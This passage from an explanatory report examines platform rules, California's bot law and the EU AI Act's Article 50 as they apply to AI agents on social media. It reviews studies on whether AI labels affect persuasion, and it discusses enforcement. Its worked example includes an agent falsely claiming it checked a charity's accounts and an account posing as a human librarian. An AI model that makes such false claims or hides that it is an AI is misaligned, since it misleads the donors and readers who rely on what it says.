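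Suppose the operator of the charity agent from the earlier example lives in Oregon and runs it on X. The profile carries X's label, names the operator in the bio and links to his account. The agent posts only text, asks readers to give to village libraries and links to the charity's donation page. One reader in Sacramento and one in Lyon each give $20.

X's rules affect the operator most from day to day. The agent may post appeals on its timeline, but X prohibits it from replying to everyone who mentions libraries. It also needs X's written approval before it can use AI to answer people who write to it. If the agent had an Instagram account and posted no AI-generated people or realistic pictures, Meta's rules would not require it to label its posts.

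In California, disclosure protects the operator from the bot law. He would probably have been safe without it, because a gift to charity is not clearly a purchase of goods or services in a commercial transaction. A bot that pretends to be human therefore breaks the law by selling a $20 drawing but perhaps not by asking for a $20 donation. A bot that lied about where the donations went could still break California's laws on fraud and charitable fundraising.

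In France, the AI Act can apply to an American operator if people use the system's output in the EU. If the agent wrote appeals in French, he would have trouble arguing that he never aimed at French readers. If he counts as the provider, he must ensure that people are informed they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction with it. The label in the agent's X profile may not be enough, because people can read and answer a post without opening the profile. He could easily fix this by having the agent mention that it is an AI in its first reply to each person. The duty to mark AI-generated output is harder for him to meet, because he depends on the model company to build in a watermark.

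| | The account openly says it is an AI | The account poses as a volunteer librarian |
|---|---|---|
| X's rules | Allowed, with the label, the linked account and approval for replies | Forbidden |
| California's bot law | No liability | Probably no liability for seeking donations, but liability for deceptive sales |
| Article 50 | Probably met, if the reader sees the notice in time | Broken, if the operator is the provider |

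The claim that the agent had checked the charity's accounts was false, and disclosure does not solve that problem, because a reader who knew that an AI wrote the claim might still have believed it. The false claim would have to be addressed under fraud and consumer protection law, which would raise the question of what the operator knew.

### When nobody knows the operator

Authorities can enforce these disclosure rules against an account's operator only if they can find that person. California's bot law places no duty on platforms, so a victim who cannot identify the operator has no one to hold responsible under it. The EU AI Act's requirement to notify readers has a similar problem. A regulator could pursue the model's supplier over missing machine-readable marks, but the supplier does not control what an operator writes in an account's bio.

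X and Reddit can suspend an account without knowing its owner's name. X's linked account helps readers complain, but that account may itself be pseudonymous, as many of the owners' accounts on Moltbook probably were. Proposed agent identifiers would have the same weakness if operators could register under invented names.

Laws that place duties on platforms work better. Indian platforms must label realistic AI video, and Chinese platforms must look for signs of AI text, regardless of who posted it. Chinese services must also verify their users' real identities, so they usually know who operates an account. This makes enforcement easier, but users lose anonymity.

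### Whether labels change what readers believe

Labeling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written it, some saw a label saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

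Labels have a clearer effect on factual claims. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants tended to assume that the AI had worked without human supervision.

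The two results are compatible. A reader can judge a policy argument on its merits but usually has to trust whoever reports a fact. If that explanation is right, a label would have helped the charity donor more than someone arguing with an agent about taxes. It would also have harmed an honest agent that had read the accounts.

Labels may matter even more when an agent asks for something. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient human staff. When they said at the start that they were bots, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers judged them less knowledgeable and less empathetic. That drop is a dishonest fundraiser's strongest reason to hide what the agent is. But the study is old, and people who now consult chatbots every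 day might react less strongly. Being a novelty also helped a few of the iLands agents.

Labels can also change how readers see unlabeled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people judge the unmarked false headlines as more accurate. Nobody has shown that the same happens with accounts, but it is likely enough to worry about. If honest operators label their agents and IntelEye doesn't, readers may become more confident that IntelEye's accounts are run by people.

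Finally, a label can only affect readers who notice it. Most experiments put the label directly in front of participants, whereas X puts it on the profile, and the label on Big sis Billie was easy to miss. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much labels affect readers in a feed.

### Evidence on enforcement

California's bot law has led to hardly any public enforcement in more than seven years. The likelier reasons seem to be that enforcers must prove intent to deceive and that anonymous operators are hard to find, though operators may also be complying. Article 50 of the EU AI Act is too recent to judge by its record of fines.

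Platforms remove many more accounts than regulators do, but their figures are hard to interpret. Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day. PPC Land corrected its report to clarify that this rate is long-standing and not a result of the new policy. The figure covers all spam and malicious bots, and it doesn't show how many agents Reddit missed. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts only posts whose "AI info" label users saw or clicked, so it can't show what share of AI material has no label.

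In 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Instagram has since introduced reach penalties, which may have improved labelling. Text written by agents is harder to detect than generated images, because many image tools attach metadata that platforms can read and text carries nothing comparable.

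Enforcement can depend on questions from outside the platform, as in a case at the Oversight Board (2026), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A page had published a post that, in the Board's view, posed a material risk of misleading the public. The Board saw obvious signs of deception and asked Meta about the accounts linked to the page. Meta then disabled three of them for engagement abuse and inauthenticity, which removed the page and the post. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme, which lets viewers pay creators.
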